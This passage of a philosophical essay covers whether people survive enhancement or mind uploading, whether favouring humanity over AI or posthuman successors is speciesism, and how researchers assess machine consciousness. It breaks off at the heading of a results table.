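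It is harder to say whether a person would survive gaining much greater intelligence or emotional range. Bostrom considers an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, who gradually turns into Joseph Haydn. Haydn may have had the better life, but Bloggs would lose all his memories and his whole personality in the change, so it's doubtful that he would be there to enjoy it. Someone who became posthuman could keep her memories and personality. Bostrom thinks the case for survival is strongest if her new capacities add to her old ones without preventing her from using the old ones, the change is gradual, and she freely chooses each step. She should also keep her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships, and the change should fit her own story of her life. He does not insist on every condition, because we don't hold emigrants or religious converts to so strict a standard.

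These conditions are sensible, but real enhancement might not meet them. A worker who accepts an implant because her rivals have one has not chosen it very freely. Even in Bostrom's own story of the 170th birthday, the old friends from the pub drop out early.

The second kind of change is gradual replacement of the brain. David Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1% of it with a silicon circuit that does the same job, then another 1%, until no neurons remain. He argues that you would survive the first step, since otherwise the ordinary death of brain cells might already be killing us, and that you would survive the later steps because each is much like the first. He adds that if you would survive a slow replacement, you should also survive one that takes seconds. The psychological theory supports his conclusion. Under the bodily theory, your survival is less certain. An animal with an artificial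 brain might go on breathing and digesting as the same animal, but if you are a living brain, you would cease to exist at some point during the replacement.

Weir objects that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced by Lego, but not 100%. Silicon circuits would do the neurons' work and Lego would not, but he thinks Chalmers cannot appeal to this difference without assuming his conclusion, that whatever does the same work preserves the same person. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider raise two more difficulties. Your family's acceptance of you after the operation would not show that you had survived, because they would also accept a perfect replica. And even if there was conscious experience at every moment, it might begin as yours and end as somebody else's. This is hard to rule out, but so is the possibility that it has already happened to you in ordinary life. If no evidence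 could ever reveal such a change, it seems a weak reason to refuse the surgery.

Survival is most doubtful when a brain is copied into software. Chalmers himself gives an argument that you would not survive. If a scanner copied you and left you alive, the copy would not be you, and destroying you afterwards would not turn the copy into you. Schneider also points out that people, like other physical things, move along a continuous path. An uploaded person would have to jump from a skull to a computer, possibly on another continent, though only information travelled there.

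A defender of the psychological theory can say that the copy is you as long as no one else has an equal claim to be you. But then destroying your body in one room helps make the copy in another room you, which is strange. Parfit avoided this problem by setting aside the question of whether the copy is you. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines talking to his replica on Mars after learning that the scanner has damaged his heart and he has a few days to live. The replica will love his wife, look after his children and finish his book. Parfit argued that this is about as good as ordinary survival, though most people in his position would still want treatment for their own heart.

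Nicholas Agar thinks we can decide whether to upload without settling any of this. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), he argues that uploading is irrational because the risk of failure can never be eliminated. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014) calls this argument Searle's Wager, after John Searle, who held that a computer does not think merely by running a program. If Searle is right, uploading would kill you and leave behind a machine that talks like you. The philosopher Neil Levy replies in *Searle's Wager* that a rule against doing anything that might entail death would forbid far too much, including crossing the road.

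The wager depends on the alternatives to uploading. Suppose medicine can give you another 500 good years in your own body, and an upload would last 5,000. If you only wanted the most years on average, uploading would make sense once you thought your chance of surviving it was above 10%. If you were going to die tomorrow, almost any chance would be worth taking. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), Agar accepts similar reasoning about radical enhancement in general, saying it makes sense to throw yourself out of a car that is heading for a cliff.

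Weir thinks transhumanists face a dilemma. They say we should want to become posthuman because we would escape death. This argument assumes that our own survival matters a great deal. But to show that we could survive as software, they say that a person is only a pattern of memories and dispositions. If Parfit is right, survival in that sense matters much less. Anyone who still values the pattern should prefer changes that disturb it as little as possible, so Weir expects a consistent transhumanism to be rather conservative.

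This is a serious problem for the way a posthuman future is advertised, but less serious for a person choosing between futures, because Parfit's argument applies to ordinary ageing too. If a weak connection to a posthuman aged 170 matters little, then the connection between a woman of thirty and the retired self she is saving for also matters less than she thought. Her connection to the posthuman, however weak, would still be stronger than her connection to anyone living after she had died an ordinary death at 85.

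### What Agar thinks we would lose

Agar's wider case does not depend on computers. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he accepts moderate enhancement, which takes people to about the best that humans can now do, and rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond that. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford 2021) reports Agar's benchmarks as the intellect of Albert Einstein, the speed of Usain Bolt and the longevity of Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122.

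John Danaher sets out one of Agar's arguments, about memory, in an article for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology. People remember the past by storing outlines and filling them in with their present knowledge and interests. Agar suggests that Ronald Reagan, who was said to have forgotten in his last years that he had been president, may have kept some of the outlines but lost the knowledge he needed to complete them. A posthuman could have the opposite problem. Danaher was proud of having just cycled 120 kilometres, but a far stronger version of him might find the ride too trivial to remember. If enough of our lives came to seem trivial, our enhanced selves would stop caring that they had ever been us.

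Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Truly Human Enhancement* calls this speculative and notes that enhancement might equally strengthen memory. Adults also treasure many things that have become easy for them. For example, they enjoy watching the film their parents took of their first steps, although walking stopped being an achievement decades ago.

Agar's argument from values is better. He says in his letter that there is nothing objectively inferior about being a chimpanzee, but that his own values would make it wrong for him to become one, and he thinks the same about becoming posthuman. He cares about Jane Austen's novels for what they tell us about human beings, and about his family in distinctively human ways. Making the change gradually would not remove the objection, since people rightly try to prevent dementia even when it comes on slowly.

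Unlike people with dementia, Bostrom's posthumans would keep their abilities. He thinks they could keep their old pleasures too, as someone who has learned to love Schoenberg may still enjoy folk songs. That seems likely for songs, but it is less clear that they could still enjoy a marriage in which only one spouse can follow the conversation.

Bostrom often compares becoming posthuman to growing up. You can do far more than you could as a baby, and although you have lost a few abilities, such as learning a language without an accent, nobody thinks growing up was bad for you. He argues that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would regard failing to do so as a misfortune. Agar answers that children mostly want to grow up, which gives their future adult selves some authority over them. On his view, an adult who does not expect to become posthuman need not care that a posthuman would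 look down on her love for her husband.

This is a good defence of people who refuse radical enhancement, but it gives others little reason to refuse. Agar allows that adults who expect to be radically enhanced should judge their present choices partly by what their enhanced selves would know. So someone who looks forward to becoming posthuman, as a child looks forward to growing up, is not obviously making a mistake. He also says that nothing would be wrong with the lives of children born posthuman, who would have no earlier values to lose.

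### Choosing with preferences that will change

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why such a choice is difficult even for an enthusiast. As Blackford summarises her definition, a transformative experience teaches you something you could learn only by having it and changes the standards by which you will judge it. One of Paul's examples is becoming a vampire. All your friends have done it and tell you it is wonderful, but they now judge it by a vampire's standards. You can't judge by your present preferences, because you don't know what the experience would be like, and it is unclear why you should defer to preferences you don't yet have.

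Agar says we should judge such a transformation by our present values. He illustrates the danger of doing otherwise with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which people taken over by aliens keep their memories but lose love and ambition, and then recommend the change to everyone else. The Notre Dame reviewer replies that segregationists in the American South also saw integration as a threat to their deepest values, but a segregationist who was later glad to have been wrong had not been harmed as the film's victims were.

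Blackford replies to Paul that our present preferences already include some openness to having different ones. People become parents, soldiers and doctors knowing that the role will change what they care about. But they can watch other parents, soldiers and doctors first, whereas nobody has yet become posthuman. Blackford therefore recommends moderate steps with pauses to take stock. This would help a good deal with longevity, since the first people to reach 130 could tell the rest of us what it is like. It would help less with a change that also altered people's idea of a good life, because the first to undergo it would, like Paul's vampires, judge it by their new values.

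### What would make our descendants human

Parfit's comparison with nations suits a species better than a person. A patient on the operating table wants a definite answer about whether she will wake up. But hardly anyone thinks humanity has a soul, so we can accept that it might survive in some respects and not in others.

Ancestry is the most obvious test of whether our descendants are human, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary. We descend from small mammals that lived among the dinosaurs, and nobody says that those animals still exist because we do. If a laboratory built an ordinary baby from chemicals, she would have no ancestors, but it would be deeply wrong to tell her she wasn't human.

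Agar prefers the usual biological test, which defines a species as a group whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. He thinks radical enhancement would probably create barriers to breeding, so the enhanced would no longer be human. Blackford doubts this. He expects ageless people to marry mostly among themselves, much as rich people in Hollywood do, but this would not cut them off from everyone else. The ability to breed together is also a poor measure of how much people have changed. An extra pair of artificial chromosomes might prevent a couple from having children without making either of them any less like us, while a woman who could live for a thousand years might be able to have children with an ordinary man.

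The form of life that monks and pirates share, from helpless infancy to a death they expect, comes closer to what people care about. People who lived to 200 would still have most of it. Shared values matter too, but they can't be enough. Danaher's artificial offspring would have values like ours without being human, and Roman slaveholders were human even though most of us detest their values.

In their 2020 research agenda on AI and human survival, Andrew Critch and David Krueger ask whether humanity would be extinct if only emulations, software copies of human brains, remained. Emulations would start with human values and memories of human childhoods, but they could not breed with anyone and would have only simulated bodies, if any. It would also matter who had been copied. The economist Robin Hanson has predicted that most emulations would be copies of a few hundred or a thousand unusually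 productive people. A thousand people copied a million times each would make a population of a billion with memories of only a thousand childhoods. If everyone else had died, it would be perverse to say that humanity had survived.

If everyone had chosen to be uploaded, the answer would depend on whether people survive the process. If they do, nobody has died, and "extinct" seems the wrong word even though *Homo sapiens* has gone. If they do not, the uploading was a mass suicide, and the emulations are more like heirs who closely resemble the dead.

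Some people find deliberate redesign more alarming than evolution, even though evolution has already turned our ancestors into something else and nobody calls that a disaster. One difference is that technology could change us far faster than natural selection did, according to an essay from the Cambridge research centre CSER. Under natural selection, parents could always recognise their children as creatures like themselves. Agar mentions John Wyndham's novel *The Midwich Cuckoos*, in which human parents cannot relate to children whose minds far surpass theirs. On the other hand, designers could choose to keep humour and affection, whereas natural selection would have eliminated these traits if they had reduced reproduction enough.

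*Weak transhumanism* (Brennan 2023) proposes redesigning humanity at a pace meant to satisfy Agar. Each generation would receive only moderate enhancements, some of them before birth or in early childhood. Whether an enhancement is moderate would be measured against the person's own starting point at the age of two or later. If everyone lived a tenth longer than their parents, a lifespan of 80 years would pass 800 in 25 generations without anyone undergoing a radical change. Parents and children could still understand each other at every stage. But people alive today would die at roughly the usual age, which Brennan admits would disappoint most transhumanists.

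### Which arguments need us to survive

Their disappointment is reasonable, because the most appealing arguments for transformation promise something to people who already exist. The story of the 170th birthday is about you, and *Letter from Utopia* comes from your possible future self. Weir quotes Bostrom's point that 150,000 people die every day without access to the technology that could make them posthuman. That is a reason to hurry only if the technology would save them. Slow medical enhancement probably would, but destroying people's brains to make copies might cause more deaths. Altman's case for merging with machines to join the winning side has the same weakness, because people who don't survive the merger wouldn't benefit from it.

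Bostrom has also written that preserving personal identity "is not everything", and that we might be satisfied if parts of ourselves flourished in someone else. Some people may feel this way, but Weir says he does not and would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles. *Letter from Utopia* would lose some of its appeal if its writer were not you but someone else who had inherited your memories.

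Other arguments do not require anyone to survive a transformation. Pearce wants future creatures not to suffer, whoever they are. Persson and Savulescu want people to be less likely to destroy the world, and a kinder next generation would serve that aim as well as making the present one kinder. Savulescu's principle of selecting the best child applies to children who do not exist yet. Anyone who wants as much happiness as possible in the future can also be indifferent to whether the happy beings were once us.

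But these arguments don't in themselves favor transformation over replacement. If it doesn't matter whether the happy beings of the future were ever human, it is hard to see why they should descend from humans, and Shiller's artificial creatures might be cheaper to make. Someone who wants posthuman descendants rather than machines needs a further reason, such as Scheffler's hope that our heirs will carry on what we have begun. Brennan's 25 generations could satisfy that hope without extending the life of anyone now alive.

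## May humans favour their own kind?

Some people would prefer human descendants to machines simply because the descendants would be our own kind. According to several accounts, Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital minds, and the quarrel helped end their friendship.

The accounts of when and where Larry Page called Elon Musk a "speciesist" disagree, and none comes from Page. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* retells the *New York Times* version, in which the two quarrelled in front of other guests at Musk's 44th birthday party in the Napa Valley in 2015. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. In an interview that Fortune (2023) reported, Musk spoke of late-night talks about AI safety at Page's house in Palo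 Alto. In April 2026 he told a jury that Page insulted him at a meeting in 2015, and that "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its founding mission, so he had an interest in making its founding sound noble.

The accounts also differ about what Page wanted. In Isaacson's version, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence. Benzinga's *Larry Page Disliked Elon Musk's Love For Humanity* says he dreamed of humans merging with machines. If that is right, the two men's views were closer than the insult suggests, since Musk told the same jury that his company Neuralink aims at "AI-human symbiosis". *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a news report in which Musk replied to Page that he was pro-human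 and liked humanity, apparently without saying why.

### The charge of speciesism

The philosopher Peter Singer made the word "speciesism" famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He argues that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them, so if a kick hurts a dog as much as it hurts a boy, the dog's pain is just as bad. In his view, discounting that pain because the victim is a dog is the same kind of mistake as discounting a black man's pain because he is black.

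Singer thinks killing a typical adult human is worse than killing a mouse, but because of self-awareness, rationality and similar capacities, not species. He calls a being with these capacities a "person". In this sense, an intelligent alien would be a person, but a newborn baby and a man with advanced dementia are not.

This argument was meant to help animals, but it can be turned against us. If our greater mental powers make our deaths worse than a mouse's, a being with far greater powers might say that its death is worse than ours. Robert Nozick argued that if we may eat animals because we are cleverer, much cleverer visitors from space could eat us for the same reason. One reply is that reaching a certain level of understanding protects us, however much cleverer the visitors are. This reply works only if no higher level also matters.

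However, Page's charge against Musk was premature in 2015. Singer's principle protects beings that have interests, and there was little reason to think any computer had them then.

### Williams and the aliens

Bernard Williams thought we could put humans first even if other beings had minds as good as ours. His essay *The Human Prejudice*, which appeared after his death in 2003, begins with the old belief that human beings have a definite importance in the universe. Some Renaissance writers thought we were splendid. Luther thought we were wretched, but that our wretchedness was of great concern to God. Bertrand Russell, who didn't believe in God, dwelt on how small and short-lived we are. Williams thinks that Russell was still confused, because we can't fail a test of cosmic importance if there is no such test. (He adds that the mathematician Frank Ramsey was less impressed than his friends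 by the size of the universe, perhaps because he weighed 240 pounds.)

If there is no cosmic point of view, someone can rescue human beings first because they matter more to us, without believing that they matter more absolutely. This is a good answer to Richard Sutton, who appealed to what he called the point of view of the universe in defending AI as our successor. It is a weaker answer to Shiller, who describes artificial creatures whose lives would matter to them.

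Williams also denies that favouring humans works as racism does. Racists have seldom thought that "he's black" was reason enough by itself. When asked for a justification, they falsely claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. But if we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking anything else about them. The practice doesn't depend on a false claim about their abilities. Williams admits that this doesn't prove the practice is free of prejudice, since a critic could say that the prejudice is so deep that nobody has had to defend it.

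Williams then asks Singer why self-awareness and rationality should matter if being human does not. If the answer is that we value them, we value human beings too. If the answer is that the world is better for containing rational creatures, Williams suspects that it relies on the cosmic point of view again.

Utilitarians such as Singer often appeal to an ideal observer, who knows about all the suffering in the world and gives it equal weight. Williams thinks that taking on every creature's suffering at once, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on that experience would annihilate the planet. In his view, we can and should extend our sympathy to animals, but we do so as human beings, not from a position outside human life.

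At the end of the essay, Williams imagines the arrival of benevolent, fair-minded aliens who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species causes trouble, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our culture. Some humans would collaborate on principle, and others would resist under the slogan "Defend humanity". The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, which Williams thinks we already rely on all the time. We don't usually have to mention it, because no other animal on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

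Now suppose the aliens conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that things here will never improve until we are gone. Williams doesn't claim that wise aliens would think this. But if they did, a human who had given up loyalty to her species could not be sure that her wish to survive was more than another selfish prejudice. Williams says the only question left then seems to be "Which side are you on?"

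### Savulescu's and Singer's replies

Savulescu answered Williams in an essay subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?". In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) quotes this essay and a reply by Singer at length and defends Williams against both.

Savulescu objects that racists only happen to offer excuses. They could treat race as a basic reason, just as Williams treats humanity. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, not how they must work. But Savulescu's point still seems damaging, because a racist who said "he's white, and I need no further reason" would be no better than one who cited bad statistics about intelligence. Lacking bad excuses therefore does little to make a preference respectable.

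Savulescu also thinks that species membership is arbitrary, because it is only a matter of chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines that we discover half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, which suggests that biology isn't what we care about. Grau answers that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, not the biologist's concept. The everyday idea is older than genetics, and it would include the silicon people.

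That answers the objection to Williams, but it makes his view less useful to anyone who wants to keep our present form. If silicon neighbours can be human because they have shared our lives, posthumans who grew up in our families might be human too. Species loyalty would then give us a reason to resist the aliens but not our own enhanced grandchildren.

The burning building case is also less clear than it looks. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu 2016) describes a version in which the people inside are permanently unconscious. They are as human as anyone else, but few of us would think that the fire brigade should do everything it can to save them. Much of our reason for rescuing ordinary people must therefore come from their being conscious persons. Being human may still count for something. Grau, following Cora Diamond, points out that we don't eat our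 dead, although a corpse is not a person. But this doesn't show that being human is reason enough to send firefighters into a burning building.

Singer and Savulescu complain that Williams's observer notices only suffering. One who also noticed happiness would see that many lives are worth living and would leave the planet alone. Grau doubts that the happiness would be much comfort, and cites *The Brothers Karamazov*, where Alyosha refuses to build a happy world on the torture of one child. Grau may be right about how the observer would feel, but it doesn't follow that impartial judgement is impossible. A nurse would be useless if she felt every patient's pain, but she can see without feeling it that ten patients in agony need morphine more than one with a headache.

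Savulescu says that self-interest could justify resisting the aliens. Grau fairly objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether people who reject species loyalty could justify resistance morally. Elsewhere in the essay, Savulescu allows that there may be a reason to choose lives far better than ours over humanity's survival.

Singer answers Williams's question by saying, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge could ever find no alternative to removing us. But if removing us were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks it would take courage to agree, and that refusing would be acting on tribal instinct.

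### Solidarity and tribal loyalty

Williams's question, "Which side are you on?", does sound tribal. Demagogues have asked it about many groups smaller than humanity, and Williams himself compares the resisters to an ethnic group defending its identity. He knew that lies and violence often come with such loyalties.

Singer's answer seems right if humans are doing something terrible. If we kept billions of conscious machines in agony and would never stop, and the aliens could free them only by removing us, a human who took our side because we are human would be like a patriot who fought to keep his country's slaves. But if the aliens only think that a nicer species would make better use of the planet, we are like a small, badly run country that a well-run neighbour wants to annex. Its citizens can refuse without thinking that they are better than their neighbours, and they wrong nobody by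 refusing. Their solidarity may feel much like tribalism, but it differs in what it is used to defend.

We still have to ask what would justify loyalty to humanity. Pugh and colleagues start with a case in which you can save either two strangers or your brother from drowning. You may save your brother, but if all three were strangers, you may not save one rather than two because he is the same race as you. So we need an account of justified partiality that includes family but excludes race.

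They suggest that humanity might qualify because of its history. Only humans share the part of our past in which we developed language, reason and culture. If a human and an equally intelligent, benevolent alien were trapped in a burning building, and you could save only one, this shared history might permit you to save the human. But it would be a weak reason, which applies only once we have met our stronger duties to all persons, human or not. If the choice were between a conscious alien and a permanently unconscious human, they think you would have to save the alien.

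This view is more careful than Williams's, but it gives us almost no reason to favour ordinary humans over posthumans, because our posthuman descendants would share all of that history with us. So would uploads, if people survive uploading. The argument does give us some reason to favour humans over aliens and perhaps over machines, though it may not exclude machines completely, since today's AI models learned to talk by training on what people have written.

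It also isn't obvious that a shared history can justify favouring humans. White people in a particular town share a history too, and that doesn't make it permissible for them to save each other first. Pugh and colleagues admit that partiality for humanity may turn out to be speciesism if nobody can defend a better basis for it.

### Could posthumans count for more than we do?

The aliens and posthumans considered so far have been our moral equals. If they had a higher moral status than ours, favouring humans out of loyalty would be much harder to justify.

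The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that any being could have a higher moral status than persons have. He thinks our status comes from the capacity to act on reasons and to hold one another accountable. You either have this capacity or you don't, and having more of it doesn't raise your status, which is why a brilliant judge has no more right to live than a muddled one. On his view, posthumans might reason far better than we do, but they would still be persons with the same moral status as us.

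Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies by distinguishing two kinds of threshold. No improvement above a strong threshold affects moral status, whereas a large enough improvement above a weak one might, though a moderate one does not. Language schools use weak thresholds. A school treats its intermediate Spanish students alike even though their ability varies a good deal, but a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. On either view we would expect all human persons to be equal, because we have only ever compared humans with one another.

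Buchanan also asks what a higher status could consist in if persons are already inviolable. Jeff McMahan answers, and Agar agrees, that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people think it permissible to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to save a whole town. Suppose, for illustration, that killing one innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 10,000 others. If killing one posthuman were permissible only to save at least ten million of us, posthumans would be more inviolable than we are, because the threshold for killing one would be a thousand times higher.

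It is hard to imagine the ability that would earn a posthuman this protection. Agar thinks we should expect this difficulty, because if the higher status depends on a form of reasoning, anyone who fully understood that reasoning could do it and would already have the status. He thinks the series of moral statuses probably doesn't stop with us, and he recommends deferring to sincere beings with much better minds. He already defers to experts in mathematics, believing them that 0.999 recurring equals 1 even though it still seems absurd to him.

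Comparing posthumans to mathematicians gives the posthumans too much credit. Agar can check the mathematicians' claim that 0.999 recurring equals 1, since a third is 0.333 recurring and three times that is 0.999 recurring. Mathematicians also gain nothing if he believes them, whereas posthumans who told us that our lives counted for less than theirs would have a stake in the answer. They might sincerely believe it, as many slaveholders did about the people they enslaved.

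Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, find it suspiciously self-serving for Buchanan to place humans just above the threshold that puts them ahead of every other animal, and to deny any further threshold that could put anyone ahead of humans. But Buchanan has a reason to deny a further threshold. Accountability is a relationship between people who can demand reasons from each other and give them. If posthumans could still explain themselves to us and listen to our complaints, we would be part of that relationship, however slow we seemed. If they could not explain why they were sacrificing us, we would have little reason to trust that they were right.

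### What higher status would permit

If Agar is right, beings with higher status could sometimes justifiably sacrifice humans in cases where humans could not justifiably sacrifice one another. They might, for example, use us in lethal medical experiments to find cures for themselves. Agar concludes that we shouldn't create such beings. Their needs would place exceptional moral demands on us, and since we have no duty to create the beings, we can avoid those demands by not doing so.

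Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that such beings could exist but does not accept that making them would be wrong. Agar expects them to make us worse off overall, much as our existence has been bad for rhesus monkeys. But people often treat monkeys wrongly, whereas Agar assumes that these beings would only do what was morally justified. If morality required them to compensate us, we might not be worse off overall.

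Douglas adds that the rich lives of higher beings might outweigh the harm to us and justify creating them. He compares this to a world with all the present animals but no people, where a godlike observer can add people. The animals would suffer as a result, but the people would often have rich lives, and it isn't clear that adding them would be wrong. If existing people became higher beings and survived the change, they would also gain extra protection from sacrifice.

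Douglas's observer, however, is not one of the animals. If rhesus monkeys could decide whether to bring humans into the world, we would hardly blame them for deciding against it. We are in the monkeys' position, so the example supports Douglas only if we should choose as if we had no stake in the result. Williams denies that we should.

Even if higher beings were justified in taking someone for an experiment, she might be permitted to run away. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and that he is also in the right when he strikes it down. Savulescu's appeal to self-interest makes more sense here than it did as an answer to Williams.

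Equal status would not remove every conflict either. Shulman and Bostrom's digital minds might have no greater right to life than ours and still benefit more from the same food, land or electricity. Buchanan's threshold would protect us from being killed for their benefit, but we might still have to share those resources with them.

### Graded concern and three cautious books

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has considered whether we could owe artificial beings less than we owe each other, even if their minds were just like ours. According to the Confucian ideal of graded love, we owe most to our families, less to neighbours and less again to foreigners. We would presumably owe still less to beings of another species, and sacrificing humanity for them might be a hateful kind of disloyalty.

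But Schwitzgebel thinks graded love could also favour the machines. If we create conscious beings and decide what they will want and where they will live, we are very close to them in one important way, as parents are to children, and he thinks we would then owe them more than we owe a human stranger with similar abilities. He imagines someone who creates an artificial being, moves it between a heaven and a hell, and tells it not to complain, because its life is worth living on the whole and it owes that life to him. Most of us would side with the creature. So anyone who believes in favouring those close to them should be especially careful about which beings they create.

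In their 2026 essay, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review three recent books that ask people to take animals and AI more seriously. They argue that each book leads the reader towards a radical demotion of humanity but stops short of it. One simple argument for that demotion assumes that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for pleasure and pain. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had a millionth of a human's capacity, together they would have more than a thousand times humanity's total capacity.

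In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch asks for proportionate precautions wherever there is a realistic possibility that a creature can feel, and would let panels of citizens decide what is proportionate. The reviewers point out that these panels would protect human interests. If seats depended on numbers, degree of sentience and the probability of sentience, insects with even a 10% chance of having a millionth of human sentience would get about a hundred seats for every human seat. No panel of human citizens would vote to raze London to save the animals that die there, but the reviewers ask what in Birch's principles rules this out.

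In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Jeff Sebo says that humans might eventually have to live mainly in the service of other beings. For the near future, he advises looking for policies that help both humans and other beings while we still meet our own needs. Reviewers of the book compare this advice to asking a murderous slave owner to be slightly less cruel. They wonder whether Sebo's principles might one day leave humans as caretakers on a planet of server farms with a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion happy minds. In *Animals, Robots, Gods* (2025), the anthropologist Webb Keane describes how people may come to treat AI as a god. This could also lead them to put its interests above their own, but Keane ends by warning against reformers.

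The reviewers endorse only the claim that if certain common principles are true, humanity deserves much less priority than it gets. One is tempted to accept this conclusion, and the other would rather reject or qualify the principles.

There is a good case for qualifying them. The insect calculation requires adding up tiny amounts of welfare until they outweigh a person, and someone can believe that an ant's pain matters without believing that enough ants would justify letting a child die. The reviewers also mention the principle that anyone who can deliberate as well as humans deserves at least equal rights. But equal rights don't add up as welfare does, because your right not to be killed doesn't get weaker when a trillion other beings acquire it. A rights-based argument for sacrificing humans would also need something like Agar's higher status.

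### Keeping ourselves and wronging others

Much of the disagreement about speciesism comes from failing to distinguish between giving priority to helping one's own and harming others to help them. Parents may pay for their daughter's piano lessons even if the money would do more good for a stranger's child, but they may not steal that child's dinner to pay for the lessons.

Humans who decline to build their replacements are like parents who pay for their child's piano lessons when the money could do more good elsewhere. If Shiller is right about the successors, these humans pass up a better outcome, but they take nothing from anyone, because a machine that nobody has built has nothing to lose. Cohen's bias towards existing value requires no more than passing up a better outcome in this way. Even the weak partiality that Pugh and colleagues defend may be enough to justify declining, since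 only what we owe to persons overrides it, and we don't owe it to possible persons to create them.

Once artificial persons exist, being human will not excuse us for torturing them, enslaving them or deleting them to use their electricity. That would be the wrong Singer had in mind, and Williams's example of the burning building doesn't justify it. Musk's reply that he was pro-human would be a good reason not to hand the world over to digital minds, but it would not justify mistreating them.

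The hardest cases arise when humans and artificial persons both already exist and there is not enough for everyone. If one human and one artificial person both needed the last of the power to stay alive, loyalty might permit us to save the human. If a thousand artificial persons needed it instead of one, the partiality that Pugh and colleagues describe would be far too weak to justify saving the human, and anyone who still did so would have to rely on Williams's argument.

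## Would the successors have anything worth having?

Even people with no loyalty to humanity would have a reason to keep it going if its successors felt nothing. Derek Shiller assumed in 2017 that well-designed artificial creatures would be conscious, and his case for replacement fails if they are not. What Faggella wants successors to carry on would also be lost. Among the writers who welcome replacement, perhaps only Nick Land, who values knowledge above anyone who might enjoy it, could consider a galaxy of busy, unfeeling machines a good outcome.

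Even if our successors were conscious, they might suffer, spend forever doing something pointless, or kill every other creature they met. So it matters what they would want as well as whether they would be conscious.

### What it takes to feel something

A being is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if it has subjective experiences, such as the taste of coffee. A coffee machine presumably has none. Having experiences is different from being able to use information, since a program can store a fact, reason with it and report it without obviously feeling anything. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, think that AI systems may already be able to use information about some of their own states in this way.

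Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever does a certain job. Pain is the state that injuries cause and that makes a creature pull away, complain and avoid the stove next time. If they are right, a computer could be in pain as long as something in it did the same job. David Chalmers also uses his case of gradual brain replacement to support a view of this kind. Throughout the surgery, you would keep saying that your coffee tasted good. If your experience were fading away, you would be completely wrong about it while still thinking clearly, which Chalmers finds hard to believe.

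The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that silicon could do everything neurons do. Some neurons seem to fire partly to clear away waste from their own metabolism, so a perfect substitute might need a metabolism too. Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. On views like his, a program running on ordinary chips would probably feel nothing, however well it talked. John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet. But a simulated calculator really does calculate, so the storm example doesn't show that a simulated brain would lack consciousness.

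Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, is one of the best-known functional theories. The brain does many things at once without our noticing. According to the theory, we become conscious of something when it wins a competition for a small shared workspace, which makes it available to the whole brain. A driver chatting to a passenger may steer for miles without thinking about the road. But if a child runs out in front of the car, the sight enters the workspace, and the driver stops talking, brakes, and may remember the moment for years.

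A machine could have such a workspace. In today's language models, each layer reads from a shared stream of information and adds to it, which is somewhat like broadcasting, but it is unclear whether anything has to compete for a place in the stream. On another theory, integrated information theory, the physical wiring matters more than the program, so the same software could be conscious on one kind of chip and not on another.

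Experiments have not settled which theory is right. In 2025 a consortium of laboratories published a test of these last two theories on 256 people, after supporters of both had agreed on what each predicted. The workspace theorists expected a burst of activity towards the front of the brain when a picture disappeared, but the experimenters mostly didn't find one. Their rivals expected lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain, and the experimenters didn't find that either.

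### Scoring the machines

Since nobody knows which theory is right, researchers have begun to check machines against several at once. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up fourteen indicators from scientific theories of consciousness, such as having a workspace with limited capacity. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the AI systems of the time, and no obvious technical barrier to building one. But they assumed that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which Seth doubts. In a follow-up in 2025 they treated the indicators as evidence that should raise or lower our confidence that a machine is conscious, not as a pass-or-fail test.

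Shiller has since tried to measure what he once assumed. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combined 13 outlooks on consciousness, from global workspace theory to the idea that anything that seems like a person is probably conscious. They listed 206 indicators, from having a model of oneself to being made of carbon, and used expert surveys to judge which ones language models and chickens have. They supplied the answers themselves for humans and for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Under each outlook, they started with a one-in-six chance that the system was conscious and adjusted it based on the relevant indicators. Then they averaged the results, giving more weight to the outlooks that experts found more plausible.

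| System | Final probability of consciousness | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
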